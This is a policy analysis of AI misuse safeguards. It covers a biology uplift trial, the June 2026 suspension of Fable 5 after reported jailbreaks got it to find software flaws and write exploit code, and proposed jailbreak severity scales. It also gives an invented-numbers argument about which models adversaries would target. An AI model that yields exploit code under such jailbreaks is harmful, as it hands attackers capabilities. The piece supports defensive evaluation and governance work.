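The best evidence on who gains from a model comes from biology, where researchers have run a randomised trial. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 novices to carry out tasks in a real laboratory that together modelled the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Some participants could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet.

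The models made no significant difference. About 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. That is about four people and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence against a very large benefit for novices, but it is compatible with a small loss or more than a doubling in their chance of success.

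The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills. A novice who can't keep cells alive won't benefit much from expert advice on designing a virus, while a trained biologist might. The trial is therefore a stronger argument against making novices the only defence target than against having biology safeguards.

Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known weapons. The higher one concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, that wants to make weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches the higher threshold if it can replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred.

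Newer models have changed which of these adversaries matters. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Hong and colleagues' result applies to models more than a year older than these, so it can't show that today's novices gain nothing. Developers now have to plan for novices while watching for when trained teams become the greater concern.

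The answer also depends on what a model is compared with. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold uses, as an example baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date stops developers from excusing each new model because a rival's is nearly as dangerous. But a comparison with older tools no longer shows what an adversary would lose if one developer blocked a request today.

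### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, one of the world's most capable models went offline because of a disagreement about that comparison. Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, US officials received reports within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model.

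On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so the company suspended the models for everyone. CNAS says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, and that it acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

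The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

Anthropic later tested the same requests on weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker only what they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, and anyone with access to the Amazon report could repeat the test.

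The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

The jailbreak may not have been the strongest one known. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, cited by CNAS, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic nevertheless wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for the model. The word "jailbroken" can describe any of these findings, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to shut down a service.

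### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

After the episode, Anthropic published its draft 0-to-4 scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different attacks it helps with
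- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw found in 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would get a higher severity level. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find it today would score zero, because the flaw is public and every security scanner detects it. By the same logic, Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero as well, if Anthropic's tests were right.

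The scale gives its highest score for capability gain to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or significantly speed up experts, but most cyber thresholds focus on help for people with little skill. A jailbreak that turned thousands of amateurs into competent hackers without helping experts might therefore cross a company's threshold but get a modest score for capability gain.

Adding the scores can also rank a jailbreak that provides little capability gain above one that provides a lot. Suppose every axis ran from 0 to 4, as the one for capability gain does. A famous, easy and broad jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 would total 13. A secret one that greatly helped experts with a few kinds of attack might score 4 for gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 6. Anthropic lets assessors raise the final level, but never lower it, when the total understates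 the danger. Its example is a jailbreak that reveals a serious, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

CNAS proposed a similar scale a few days before Anthropic published its four criteria. Its axes are universality, depth, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely people can obtain or reproduce it. The main addition is depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a conversation or a long agent task. This matters because someone planning a serious attack usually needs sustained help. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and match the response to the severity, with options ranging from a patch to cutting off public access.

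The criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's November proposal closely resemble three of Anthropic's. Ferreira compares the proposal to CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that security teams have long used to rate the severity of software flaws.

Experience with CVSS suggests some caution about jailbreak scores. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that fixing software flaws in order of their CVSS severity scores alone was no better than picking them at random. The scores didn't show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether attackers could reach it. The US government has since stopped basing its agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because the same technique is much more dangerous on a model that controls a company's systems than on a customer-service chatbot. Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose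 models it grades, and would prefer that an independent body run it, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards.

### Does the weakest model set the risk for everyone?

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an adversary refused by one model will probably try others, so everyone's security depends largely on the weakest leading models the adversary can reach. Anthropic relied on the same idea when it compared Fable 5 with weaker models.

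The argument assumes that the models are interchangeable. In practice, an adversary cares about both breaking through and what they gain. If they commit to one model, they should choose the one with the highest *b* × *u*. The numbers in this table are also invented.

| Model | Chance of breaking through (*b*) | Uplift (*u*), percentage points | *b* × *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: most capable, well defended | 2% | 5 | 0.1 |
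| B: less capable, poorly defended | 80% | 2 | 1.6 |
| C: open-weight, safeguards removed | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |

The adversary should choose model B. If A's developer halves the chance of a jailbreak, the adversary's expected gain doesn't change. If B's developer matches A's safeguards, the adversary switches to C and their expected gain falls from 1.6 to 1.0 points. Better safeguards on closed models can't reduce it further.

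The model with the weakest safeguards doesn't always determine the risk. Here that model is C, which is not the adversary's best choice. Model A would become the best choice if a new version added 90 points, since 2% of 90 is 1.8. A developer whose model has a unique ability is therefore responsible for most of the risk from that ability, however weak its rivals' safeguards are.

Some evidence supports the argument, such as Anthropic's account of Zhipu switching from Fable to less protected models. The results for newer models also give adversaries a reason to switch. At the success rates for chemical weapons in Gray Swan's November tests, and if attempts were independent, an adversary who made ten attempts on Gemini 4 Neon would have a 44% chance of at least one success, compared with 13% on GPT-6.2 Astra and 31% if the attempts were split equally between the two.

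Each switch, however, requires a new account and often a new jailbreak, and it gives another company a chance to notice the adversary. FAR.AI describes this as a race to find a vulnerable model before giving up or attracting attention. Developers could make it harder for the adversary to succeed by warning one another about suspicious customers, though sharing customers' data would raise privacy problems.

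People draw opposite conclusions from the same argument. Anthropic uses a version of it to explain why it no longer promises to meet its strictest standards alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. FAR.AI concludes that every developer should meet its Minimal Standard, and suggests that governments could require it of any model they buy. A minimum would help with models like B. It would also take away the excuse, available to any developer, that its own safeguards hardly matter while a rival's are worse.

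Anthropic makes an exception for a developer that is clearly ahead. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Most estimates put open-weight models only four to seven months behind, so a lead in any particular ability may not last long.
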